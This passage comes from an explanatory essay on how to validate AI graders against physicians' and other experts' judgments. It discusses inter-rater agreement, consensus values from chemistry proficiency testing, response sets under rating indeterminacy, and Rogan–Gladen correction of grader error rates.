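Macro-F1 counts the two verdicts equally, however rare one of them is. A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' judgments, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

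GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709. HealthBench also reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the model. On these figures, GPT-4.1 agrees with the physicians about as often as they agree with one another.

We can use the data to check roughly how demanding this standard is. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases. If two physicians judged each case, then out of 1,000 cases they would agree on "met" in about 658, agree on "not met" in about 117, and split on 225. The table shows how different sets of verdicts would score against these physicians' pooled judgments.

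| Verdicts compared with a physician's | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| "Met" every time | 0.44 |
| A second physician's | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1's, as reported | 0.71 |
| Those of a grader that matches the physicians whenever they are unanimous | 0.80 to 0.86 |

The range in the last row depends on how the grader votes when the physicians split. GPT-4.1 does about as well as a second physician, as the argument requires. Borgohain and Mariathas go further, suggesting that GPT-4.1's score mainly reflects a cap set by the physicians' disagreement. But if HealthBench also pools the judgments, disagreement alone would not lower a grader's score below about 0.80, so GPT-4.1 must often have contradicted physicians who agreed with each other.

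A third physician would sometimes contradict a unanimous pair too. But with 186 physicians, one person's misreading of a criterion affects only the cases that person judges. GPT-4.1 grades every conversation, so if it misreads a criterion, the mistake can recur in all of them. Replacing the whole panel with a grader is therefore much riskier than replacing one member, even if the grader agrees with physicians as often as another physician would.

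### What the physicians' disagreement consists of

The argument for parity is stronger if physicians disagree for reasons that a team can find and remove. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for such reasons by dividing up the variance of the physicians' verdicts. They attributed 2.4% to differences in physicians' leniency and 15.8% to differences in how easy the criteria are to meet. They interpreted the residual 81.8% as disagreement specific to the case, made up of physicians' differing reactions to it and plain inconsistency.

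The residual also contains variation between cases, because the model has a term for the physician and one for the criterion but none for the case. Suppose one reply asks about kidney disease and another does not, and both physicians mark the first "met" and the second "not met". The physicians agree completely, but their verdicts vary from reply to reply, and that variation goes into the residual.

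The rate of splits roughly indicates how much of the variance is really disagreement. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, two physicians judging the same case differ by 1 on about 22% of cases and by 0 on the rest, so their average squared difference is 0.22. The variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for about 60% of it, including the 2.4% that comes from some physicians being more lenient than others. Another 16% comes from the criteria, and the remaining 23% or so is differences between replies that the physicians agree about.

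Disagreement is still the largest part, but the physicians' verdicts have more in common than a residual of 81.8% suggests. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas mention a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A larger panel would help if HealthBench's physicians are similarly inconsistent, but not if they hold settled views that differ.

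The study's most useful result, which does not depend on the residual, comes from 711 conversations (8,526 cases) in which physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases without uncertainty, 13.4% of those in which the medicine itself was uncertain, and 28.0% of those in which context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. Compared with cases without uncertainty, the odds of a split (split cases divided by unanimous ones) were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and 1.01 times as high when the medicine was uncertain.

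This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on agreement, because a team can often supply the missing context. The chatbot team could add the patient's age and kidney function to its test questions. But Borgohain and Mariathas compared different conversations rather than adding context to the same ones. They also did not adjust for the criterion, and the rate of splits ranged from 19% for criteria about hedging to 30% for criteria about seeking context. Missing context might therefore explain less of the difference than it seems to. Even if the comparison is accepted as it stands, the labels account for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split.

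The result for medical ambiguity is easy to misread because physicians may agree that a reply about a disputed treatment should mention the dispute without knowing which side is right. Their agreement is about how the reply should be written, and it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether the treatment harms patients.

### Two panels and a harsh grader

HealthBench compares individual physicians, while *ClinConsensus* compares two separate panels of physicians. *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 cases written for Chinese clinical practice, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Both panels judged 11 models' answers to 250 of the cases, making 82,500 judgments per panel. The first panel had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents. The second had 45, all more senior than residents.

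The macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772, but it varied with the model whose answers they were judging, from 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.706 for Kimi K2.5. On one case about a patient with diabetes and chest symptoms, it was 0.921 for Grok 4.1 Fast's answer and only 0.253 for Claude Opus 4.6's. Many of the disputes over Claude's answer were about whether general advice met a criterion that called for specific steps. A grader that has to agree with experts only as well as they agree with one another can therefore pass with lower agreement on some models' answers than on others'.

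The researchers then compared three graders with each group: GPT-5.1, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, and a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained on physicians' judgments.

| Grader | Macro-F1 with first group | Macro-F1 with second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' judgments | 0.844 | 0.808 |

GPT-5.1 comes close to meeting the standard of parity, and the other two meet it. But GPT-5.1 is much harsher than either group of physicians, marking 36.9% of criteria as met where they marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A team that treated its verdicts as a physician's would understate the share of criteria met by 14 to 17 points. The correction that turned the chatbot team's 600 passes into 630 could fix this, but a team that looked only at macro-F1 would not know a correction was needed.

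The effect on comparisons between models was smaller. When the researchers graded the full benchmark with GPT-5.1 and with the trained version of Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.2 ranked first under both graders, and four of the top five models under GPT-5.1 were also in the top five under Qwen3-8B. So parity may be enough for a rough ranking even when it is not enough for a statement such as "this model meets half of the criteria".

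The trained grader predicted each group's judgments better than the other group did. But it had learned from 52,209 examples of physicians' judgments, so this result alone does not make it a better judge of medicine than the physicians. The test answers came from models that were not used in training, but they apparently addressed the same 250 cases used in training.

### When the alternative is a nonexpert

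An AI grader often replaces someone less qualified than a physician. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with three administrative assistants, who each graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology, who each graded 48 answers to specialized biology questions. GPT-4.1 graded the same material from the same rubrics. The researchers measured each grader's average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale.

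GPT-4.1 was 3 points closer to the experts than the assistants were on essays and 1.5 points closer on biology, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. The assistants took more than a thousand times as much time and money. Dev and colleagues describe the human comparison as a small, preliminary pilot, and three people per subject cannot represent nonexperts in general. Still, the result supports the practical side of the argument, that using the grader has no obvious disadvantage for a developer who can't afford experts and would otherwise hire nonexperts.

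The RAND study treats the experts' scores as correct, so it can only show which grader agrees more closely with them. Dev and colleagues themselves suspect that incorrect expert labels and ambiguous questions may keep these benchmarks from measuring any further improvement.

### How chemists build a consensus value

Analytical chemists have long experience of using agreement as a reference, and they have written rules for when it is good enough. In a proficiency test, an organizer sends portions of the same material, such as soya flour, to many laboratories. Each laboratory measures, say, the copper content without knowing the right answer. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, set out the procedure for IUPAC, the international union of chemists. The organizer gives each laboratory a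 score

z = (x − xₐ) / σₚ

where x is the laboratory's result and xₐ is the assigned value, the organizer's best estimate of the true one. The fitness-for-purpose deviation, σₚ, is the standard deviation that people who use such measurements can tolerate. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond −3 or 3 calls for an investigation.

The assigned value can come from a reference laboratory, from a certified material or from mixing a known amount of the substance into the sample. All of these can be expensive or impractical, so organizers most often use a consensus of the participants' own results. The protocol tells them to proceed as follows:

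1. Remove invalid results, such as those in the wrong units, and extreme outliers, for example those more than 50% away from the median.
2. Plot the rest. If they form one roughly symmetric peak, calculate a robust mean and a robust standard deviation, which give less weight to distant results. If the robust standard deviation is below about 1.2σₚ, use the robust mean as the assigned value.
3. If the results are lopsided or more spread out than that, draw a smoothed curve through them and look for separate peaks. A single, roughly symmetric peak still allows the robust mean, and so do minor peaks that come from outliers and make up less than about 5% of the area.
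4. If there are two or more substantial peaks, look for independent information that shows which is correct, and use that one.
5. If there is no such information, abandon the consensus value and give no laboratory a score for that round.

Even a sound consensus has an uncertainty, u, which the protocol estimates as the robust standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results. If u² is at most a tenth of σₚ², the organizer issues the scores without a warning. If it is more than a tenth, the organizer adds a warning, such as the label "provisional". The organizer also chooses an upper limit for u², between a tenth and a half of σₚ², above which it issues no scores.

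An example in the protocol shows why the search for peaks matters. A scheme had changed the chemical form in which laboratories were to report a result. In the first round after the change, the results from 65 laboratories had a robust mean of 95.8 parts per million but formed two peaks, at 78.6 and 101.5. The higher peak was 1.29 times the lower, close to the ratio of 1.35 between the molecular masses of the new and old forms. The organizers could conclude that the laboratories in the lower peak had used the old form by mistake, and they took 101.5 as the assigned value.

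Thompson and colleagues limit their protocol to results on a numerical scale with equal intervals. *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (ISO 13528; International Organization for Standardization, 2022) also covers categories and ordered grades. A note in the standard extends its procedures to expert opinion, provided that experts report their opinions in a form that allows objective comparison with an independent reference value or a consensus statistic. The note's example is sorting items into known categories, which is easier than judging whether a reply is suitably cautious.

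### A chatbot reply under the chemists' rules

Suppose 16 physicians score the overall quality of one chatbot reply from 0 to 100, and the team has decided that it can tolerate a standard deviation of 5 points. Treating the scores as an equal-interval scale is itself an assumption. The physicians give

7, 62, 64, 66, 67, 68, 69, 70, 70, 71, 71, 72, 73, 74, 76, 78

The physician who gave 7 used a scale from 0 to 10, so the team removes that score. The other 15 scores form a single peak with a robust mean of 70.1 and a robust standard deviation of about 4.6, which is below the limit of 6 (1.2 times 5). The uncertainty of the consensus is 4.6/√15, or about 1.2 points. Its square is about 1.4, or 6% of σₚ² (25), so the team can use 70.1 without a warning. A grader that gives the reply 83 has a z-score of 2.6, which is questionable but doesn't require action if it happens only once.

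With only three physicians and the same spread, u² would be 28% of σₚ². The consensus would need a warning, and a strict organizer would not use it at all. In general, if the experts' spread equals σₚ, u² is σₚ² divided by the number of experts, so a consensus needs at least ten experts to avoid a warning. Thompson and colleagues consider even the statistical uncertainty undesirably high with fewer than about 15 participants. Panels of two or three, which are common in AI evaluation, are well below both numbers.

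A second reply divides the physicians:

46, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 54, 72, 73, 74, 75, 75, 76, 78, 80

The robust mean is about 64, but no physician gave a score within eight points of it. The robust standard deviation is about 15, far above the limit of 6, and a smoothed curve of the scores has peaks near 50 and 75. The team now has to find out why the scores split. If the lower group marked the reply down for a dosage that conflicts with the drug's official leaflet, the team can use the lower peak, because the leaflet is independent information. If the two groups only disagree about how cautious a reply should be, the team should abandon the consensus under the rules.

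Teams that evaluate AI systems rarely have such a rule. A majority vote of three always produces a label, and an average always produces a number. In HealthBench, most split cases are ties between two physicians, so they have no consensus grade. Leaving them out would follow the chemists' practice, but it would make the grader look better, as leaving out ties did in MT-Bench. The team would have to report how many cases it left out and say that its result does not apply to similar cases.

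### Errors that all the experts share

The most obvious objection to any consensus is that it hides errors its participants share, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledge. If most laboratories are biased in the same direction, the assigned value will be biased that way too, and a laboratory with the right answer may score very badly. The perfect grader in the earlier example lost marks for the same reason when it was scored against a fallible physician.

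Defenders of consensus can reply by citing chemistry's record. Thompson and colleagues report that, in long experience, consensus values have usually been very close to reliable values from other methods, such as known mixtures and certified materials. They say a bias across the whole population is rare except in small groups that use the same method. If experts in one field are usually right when they agree, experts in another may be too.

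This is hard to transfer from chemistry, where agreement among laboratories is partly a result of traceability. Good laboratories calibrate their instruments with certified materials, and Thompson and colleagues expect close agreement when laboratories do this properly. That agreement tends to be right because each laboratory is already linked to a reference outside the group. Physicians know the same clinical literature, but none of them has calibrated a sense of "suitably cautious" against a certified reply.

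Thompson and colleagues make an exception for groups that use the same method. Laboratories in a proficiency test normally choose their own method, so their errors often have different causes. Physicians who trained from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines are more like laboratories that share a method.

The chemists also set their tolerance differently. In proficiency testing, they base σₚ on what users of the results need. Thompson and colleagues advise against using the participants' own spread, because about 95% of laboratories would then receive an acceptable score in every round, however poor their work was. Such scores show which laboratories are out of line with the others but not whether any are good enough. The argument for parity likewise uses the experts' own disagreement, rather than users' needs, to decide how much disagreement to allow the grader. A vaguer rubric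 would make the experts disagree more and so make the grader's test easier to pass.

A team can avoid that last problem by deciding in advance how large an error its users can tolerate. If a pass rate 15 points too low would lead the health service to withdraw a useful chatbot, then GPT-5.1 graded too harshly in *ClinConsensus* to be used without correction, however well its verdicts agreed with the physicians'. But such a tolerance does not account for the physicians' own errors.

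Chemistry's record exists because chemists could compare many consensus values with independent ones. The chatbot team could begin a similar record for false statements by running the week-long check on 50 replies about which the physicians were unanimous. If all 50 verdicts held up, the team could say with 95% confidence that unanimous physicians are wrong on no more than about 6% of such replies. The team has no independent value to compare with the majority verdict on "suitably cautious". When the physicians split into two groups over that criterion, the team can publish the whole spread of results and give no score, as a chemist would after abandoning a consensus.

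## The view that the reference is a range of acceptable grades

Under the chemists' rules, the team has no score when physicians disagree about whether a reply is suitably cautious. Many researchers who study human labelling would say that the disagreement is itself the result. They attribute many such splits to rating indeterminacy, meaning that competent physicians could reasonably pass or fail the reply. The validation set contains a single "pass" only because someone told each physician to choose one grade and then counted the votes. On this view, the reference should be the whole range of grades that physicians find acceptable, and a good grader reproduces that range.

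### From one correct label to a spread of labels

Aroyo and Welty (2015) gave an early statement of this view in *Truth Is a Lie*. They asked crowdworkers to mark the relation between two terms in medical sentences. One sentence reported that patients with severe kidney failure who receive gadolinium agents show signs of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some workers marked the relation as "side effect" and others as "cause", and Aroyo and Welty considered both answers reasonable.

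Workers could mark several relations for each sentence, so the counts show how clear the sentence is. All the workers marked "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence that described using DDT against the insects that carry typhus while antibiotics were scarce, because a reader has to infer what the antibiotics do.

The usual response to such disagreement is to write longer guidelines. Aroyo and Welty found that this removes disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators have to choose labels they may not believe are right. For example, one set of guidelines counted Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital because a sentence said she had come somewhere else to get away from it.

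Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible variation between annotators, as distinct from errors caused by such things as lapses of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the different answers cannot all be right. Some researchers resolve the variation by voting, discarding contested items or inferring a hidden true label. Others train models on the full set of labels, but Plank notes that most of them still test those models against a single label per item.

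*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022), which uses "calibration" in the machine-learning sense, showed what can go wrong with such a test. It used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model that predicted exactly how the votes divide would give 60% to an answer with 60 votes. Its top answer would always match the majority, making it 100% accurate, but its average confidence would be much lower. The standard test counts that gap as error, and gave the perfect predictor an error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary language model.

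Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted and human shares directly, for each item:

distance = ½ × sum over the answers of |predicted share − human share|

The perfect predictor then scores 0 and the ordinary model scores 0.26. A common adjustment to the model's confidence cut its error on the standard test from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced this distance only from 0.26 to 0.22.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025, makes the stronger claim that project managers often manufacture the consensus. Crowdworkers frequently report that they risk losing pay when their answers depart from the instructions, so they give the answer they think the client wants. Their agreement may then reflect the terms of the job more than the items.

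### Forced choice and response sets

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI graders. A rater can either pick one option, which is called forced choice, or mark every option that could reasonably apply, which gives that rater's response set. A pass-or-fail question has three possible response sets: pass only, fail only, and both.

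A matrix F connects the two ways of asking. Each entry is the probability that a rater with a given response set picks a given option when forced to choose. If raters who accept both grades choose between them at random, the matrix is

| | Pass only | Fail only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes "pass" | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Votes "fail" | 0 | 1 | ½ |

If θ lists the shares of raters with each response set, and O lists the shares of votes for each option, then

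O = Fθ

Suppose two hospitals each have 100 physicians grade the same chatbot reply for caution. At the first hospital, 60 physicians would accept only a pass and 40 would accept only a fail. At the second, 30 would accept only a pass, 10 would accept only a fail, and 60 would accept either. When forced to choose, those 60 split evenly. Both hospitals therefore report 60 passes and 40 fails, but 40% of the physicians at the first hospital would accept a fail, compared with 70% at the second.

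The team cannot detect this difference from the votes, even if it knows the matrix. A 60–40 split is consistent with anywhere from 0% to 80% of physicians accepting both grades. Asking more physicians would only make the estimate of the split more precise.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced-choice votes if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning it has one option for every possible response set. If every response set contains a single option, each column of the matrix has a 1 in a different row and zeros elsewhere, so the equation has only one solution. A response set with two options adds a column that is a mixture of two others. In the table, the "both" column is half the "pass only" column plus half the "fail only" column. Replacing two physicians who accept both grades with one who accepts only a pass and one who accepts only a fail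 therefore leaves the expected votes unchanged. The theorem assumes that raters make no mistakes and that raters with the same response set for an item choose from it with the same probabilities.

For a pass-or-fail question, the remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both grades are reasonable. Unlike the guidelines that Aroyo and Welty criticized, this does not make raters treat an ambiguous case as settled. This approach becomes impractical on longer scales, because a five-point scale has 31 possible response sets. The framework does not cover continuous scales.

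### Calibrating a grader against a range

Forced choice can also make two raters with identical response sets look different. Suppose a strict grader accepts each grade as often as the second hospital's physicians do, but votes "fail" whenever it finds both grades reasonable. The table compares this grader with one that passes everything. Each grader's percentages come from asking it the same question many times.

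| | Votes "pass" | Votes "fail" | Accepts a pass | Accepts a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hospital's physicians | 60% | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Strict grader | 30% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Grader that passes everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A team that compares majority verdicts will prefer the grader that passes everything, because only its verdict matches the physicians'. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the last two columns instead. For each output, the grader's error is the sum of the squared differences between its figures and the physicians', and the team averages these errors over the validation set. Here the strict grader's error is 0, and the error of the grader that passes everything is 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.50.

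Whoever uses the results then decides what to do with open cases. A health service might withhold any reply for which at least half of the physicians would accept a fail. It would send this reply if it used the first hospital's figures and withhold it if it used the second's. A website for doctors might withhold a reply only if fewer than half would accept a pass, so it would send this one whichever figures it used. Under forced choice, what happens to open cases depends instead on the raters' habits, and no one notices.

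This kind of reference can have a stated uncertainty, which a consensus label usually lacks. The share of a particular group of physicians who would accept a fail has a true value, which a team can estimate by polling a random sample of the group. If the share is 70%, the standard error is 26 percentage points with three physicians, 10 points with 20 and 5 points with 100. But a grader calibrated to this reference predicts only what physicians would accept. That may be all there is to predict about a response's caution, but whether its statements are false doesn't depend on what physicians accept.

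### Eight graders on eleven tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much the question format matters, using eight commercial models as graders on 11 tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and summary quality. The models, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now out of date. Each model answered every question ten times as a forced choice and ten times as a response set.

The models resolved open cases very differently. When a model had called a summary "not fluent", the probability that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

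The existing datasets contained only forced-choice votes from humans, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They assumed that a fraction β of the raters who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and varied β over the range they had measured in the models. They then used various measures of agreement to select the best grader, and checked how well it decided which outputs to suppress and estimated how common a property is.

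On toxicity, Mistral Small's decisions were the most consistent with the human response sets, but it ranked seventh of eight models on forced-choice agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on that measure, though its decisions were 30% less consistent with the humans' than Mistral Small's were. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, and choosing it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. On some tasks, the usual measures did rank the best grader first.

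Comparing response sets selected better graders than any forced-choice measure for every value of β. It did almost as well when the team estimated the matrix from a small sample of at most 200 raters who had answered in both forms. Comparing whole distributions of votes instead of majority verdicts also helped, and the best such measure came close to response sets until β reached 0.2 or 0.3.

These results show how badly the usual validation can fail, but not how often it does. The toxicity ranking depends on simulated human response sets, and the researchers chose comments on which raters disagreed. Response sets also succeeded partly because the researchers used the same simulated sets to select the graders and to evaluate them.

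The explanation for the failures has better support. In a separate simulation with 50 artificial graders, the usual measures worked about as well as response sets when humans and graders leaned the same way on open cases, but failed when they leaned in opposite directions. A team can check for opposite leanings by having its physicians and its grader answer a sample of questions in both forms.

### Mistakes inside the range

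A physician may accept a reply because the criteria allow it or because the physician has missed a dangerous dose. A range built from what physicians accept includes both the valid judgments and the mistakes. Plank describes separating errors from genuine variation as an open challenge, and Baan and colleagues list it as a limitation of their method.

One reply is to remove poor raters before building the range. Aroyo and Welty leave out the least clear sentences, compare each worker's answers with everyone else's, and discard workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and with every other individual. This removes people who click at random, but it would also discard a lone specialist who was right, and it cannot detect a mistake that most of the panel makes.

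Their own study contains such a mistake. One sentence said that haemophilia and a joint disease were related, but not how. Medical experts marked the relationship as "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, while the crowd read the sentence literally. A panel of only such experts would have agreed on the wrong answer, and the check on individual raters would not have detected the error.

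Guerdan and colleagues account for rater error in a fuller version of their model, which adds a second matrix giving the probability that a rater reports a response set other than the one they would endorse on careful reflection. In simulations, such errors hardly changed the ranking of graders when response sets were the reference. But the simulated graders departed from the human answers independently of the humans' mistakes, and a real grader may share those mistakes. Errors that favoured one option also biased the estimates of how common a property was, so a pass rate can be wrong even if the ranking is right.

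Defenders of ranges can fairly answer that a majority vote also hides mistakes, along with the dissent that might have exposed them. But calling some grades acceptable assumes that others are not. When two physicians disagree about whether a fail is even reasonable, the team again has a disagreement to settle, now over response sets (the grades each physician considers reasonable) instead of single grades.

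### Whose range, and how many raters

A range also depends on whom the team asks. Munir and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable groups in Chicago, in which community members labelled more posts as aggressive than students did. They also cite evidence that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. A different mix of people would produce a different range, and a grader calibrated to one panel's range could look biased when compared with another's.

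Pollsters deal with this by naming the population they sampled, and Guerdan and colleagues do the same for their raters, for example licensed radiologists. This makes the result clear but doesn't show which population should count. Munir and colleagues say the students underestimated aggression, which assumes that the community members were right. There may be good reasons to trust people who know a neighbourhood, but a wider range of labels isn't one of them.

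Estimating the range takes many grades per item. Aroyo and Welty needed at least 15 workers per sentence before the spread of answers stabilized, and Guerdan and colleagues found that one to three ratings per item led to poor choices of grader whatever the measure. If 15 physicians graded each of the chatbot team's 200 replies, the team would need 3,000 grades instead of 600.

The team could have a model predict the range and spend its physicians' time only where the prediction is doubtful. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, divides the uncertainty about the next expert's label into two parts:

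total uncertainty = disagreement among the experts + ignorance of how the experts divide

More labels reduce only the ignorance, so an evenly split panel is no reason to collect more if the grader has already predicted the split correctly. Lail chose a tenth of the items in ChaosNLI for further labelling. Choosing them by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so estimating ignorance has not yet been shown to be worth the extra complexity on real data.

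Predicting the range is hard even for a recent model. Lail had GPT-5.6 Terra predict how the ChaosNLI annotators would split their votes, and its error was three times the difference between two random halves of the annotators. An error that size is roughly equivalent to giving 24 of every 100 votes to the wrong answer. The much older model that Baan and colleagues tested missed by 22 to 26 votes on part of the same dataset, although it had been trained for the task. GPT-5.6 Terra's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, so a team could not have used its confidence to spot the poor predictions.

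### How much disagreement better questions would remove

If most disagreement came from missing information, a team could supply it and keep a single correct grade. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested this by adding context to questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" The context was the asker's answers to follow-up questions, for example about high blood pressure. For each of three pairs of models, three people compared the two models' answers to 100 questions, with and without the context.

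Agreement was the average share of the three judgments that matched the majority, so a two-to-one split already counts as 67%. Agreement was 66% to 71% without context and 74% to 76% when both the models and the people had the context. The increase was statistically significant for only one pair. The share of judgments that differed from the majority fell by a tenth to a quarter.

The HealthBench data suggest a similarly limited gain. If adding context to the conversations that lack it lowered their rate of splits to that of conversations without uncertainty, the overall rate in the sample that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed would fall from about 19% to 13%.

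Context affected AI graders more than people. When evaluators saw the context but the models' answers stayed the same, agreement rose by 8 to 11 points among AI graders and by 3 to 5 among people. The AI graders also changed which model they preferred in all three pairs, though one pair had been almost tied. People's preferred model stayed the same in every pair. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI graders check whether an answer meets each stated requirement, which magnifies small differences. Adding context may therefore make a team's AI graders agree more with one another without making them agree more with its experts.

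Indeterminacy explains at most part of the disagreement that remains. Some comes from carelessness and some from answers of nearly equal quality. Some probably comes from vague criteria, since knowing a patient's kidney function does not settle what "suitably" means. A team can estimate indeterminacy more directly by asking physicians to mark every grade they consider acceptable. If 60% of them mark both grades for a fully described patient, more context is unlikely to produce a single correct grade.

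### When a decision needs one answer

The health service has to either send a reply or withhold it, so it must turn a range of acceptable grades into a decision. Guerdan and colleagues let the user do this by setting a threshold for the share of experts who would accept a given grade. A majority vote also uses a threshold, set at one half by convention and applied after each rater has privately chosen one grade in cases where several seemed acceptable. Setting the threshold openly lets the health service be stricter about drug doses than about tone.

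The service can defend its threshold for "suitably cautious" as a policy about how much caution it wants, but it cannot defend a threshold for "harmful" in the same way. Suppose that 30% of physicians would accept the grade "harmful" for a reply about a rare drug combination. The service would withhold the reply with a threshold of 20% and send it with a threshold of 50%, but 30% is not the probability that the combination hurts a patient. To choose a threshold for harm, the service needs to know how often physicians who give such a warning turn out to be right, which the range of their grades does not show.

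## The view that the true grade can be estimated from fallible raters

A team may be able to estimate how often physicians' warnings are right without knowing the true grades. Medical statisticians have long faced a similar problem in evaluating tests for diseases that no test can diagnose definitively. They noticed that imperfect tests can be used to assess one another. If two tests fail for unrelated reasons, they will mostly agree on the cases that both get right, so their pattern of agreement helps show how accurate each test is. AI researchers have begun to draw on this work. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), for example, cites several medical papers on evaluating tests without a gold standard, the medical term for a definitive reference.

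On this view, each chatbot reply has one true grade that nobody observes, and every rater, human or AI, reports it with certain error rates. If several raters grade the same replies, a team can estimate the true grades and the error rates together. The estimates come with a stated uncertainty and can show that most raters were wrong about a reply.

### Correcting a grader whose error rates are known

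The simplest method still treats the human label as correct. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders. Let θ be the share of replies that deserve to pass. The grader's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad replies that it fails. Its overall pass rate, p, includes good replies passed correctly and bad replies passed by mistake:

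p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the chatbot team's validation set, the grader passed 108 of the 126 replies that the physicians' majority passed, and failed 62 of the 74 that the majority failed. Its sensitivity is therefore 85.7% and its specificity 83.8%. If it passes 600 of 1,000 new replies, the formula gives an estimate of 630 good replies, the same result as the team's earlier correction.

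The two corrections give different estimates when the quality of the replies changes. If the grader passes only 400 of 1,000 replies from a worse version of the chatbot, the earlier correction gives 495 good replies, because it assumes that a passed reply always has a 90% chance of being good. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is 342, and it is the better choice if the grader recognizes good and bad replies as well as before. When good replies are rarer, a larger share of the grader's passes will be mistakes.

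The correction can matter a lot. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. When at least one reviewer was human, it found a match in about 5% to 8% of pairs. The formula corrects 5% to about 2%, because most of the apparent matches at that rate are false positives. It barely changes a rate of 20%, which is typical of pairs of AI reviewers.

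Statisticians call the denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often. Any mistake in the assumed error rates is divided by J, so the weaker the grader, the more the mistake distorts the estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. In biology, reusing one model's calibration for both could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

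### When the human label is a measurement too

Rogan and Gladen's formula removes only the grader's errors relative to its reference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to people's choices between chatbot answers and treats those choices as ground truth. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues drop that assumption and add the human's error rates as a second layer of measurement.

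The same formula can correct a physician's pass rate. In an earlier example, 90% of replies deserved to pass, and a physician who was right on 85% of good replies and 85% of bad ones passed 78%. The formula gives (0.78 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 90%, the true rate. But the team has to know how accurate the physician is. If it assumes the physician is right 90% of the time, the estimate is 85%, and if it assumes 80%, the estimate is 97%.

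The physician's errors also distort the grader's calibration. Suppose the grader passes 95% of good replies and fails 90% of bad ones, and its errors are independent of the physician's. Out of 1,000 replies, the physician fails 220, of which 135 are good replies failed by mistake. The grader fails about 83 of the 220. A team that treats the physician's verdicts as true will conclude that the grader's specificity is 38%, when it is 90%.

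Choi and colleagues correct this with two equations. Let x be the share of all replies that are good and that the grader passes, and y the share that are bad and that it passes. If the physician passes a share s of good replies and a share f of bad ones, then

share that both pass = sx + fy

share that only the grader passes = (1 − s)x + (1 − f)y

In the example, 72.8% of replies pass both the rater and the grader, and 13.7% pass only the grader. With s at 0.85 and f at 0.15, the solution is x = 0.855 and y = 0.010. Dividing x by the share of good replies (0.90) gives the grader's true sensitivity, 95%, and dividing y by the share of bad replies (0.10) gives its true false-pass rate, 10%.

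This works only if the physician's error rates are known and the two raters' errors are independent. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that one human label per output is generally not enough to determine a model's accuracy if the human's reliability is unknown. They suggest repeated or adjudicated labels.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

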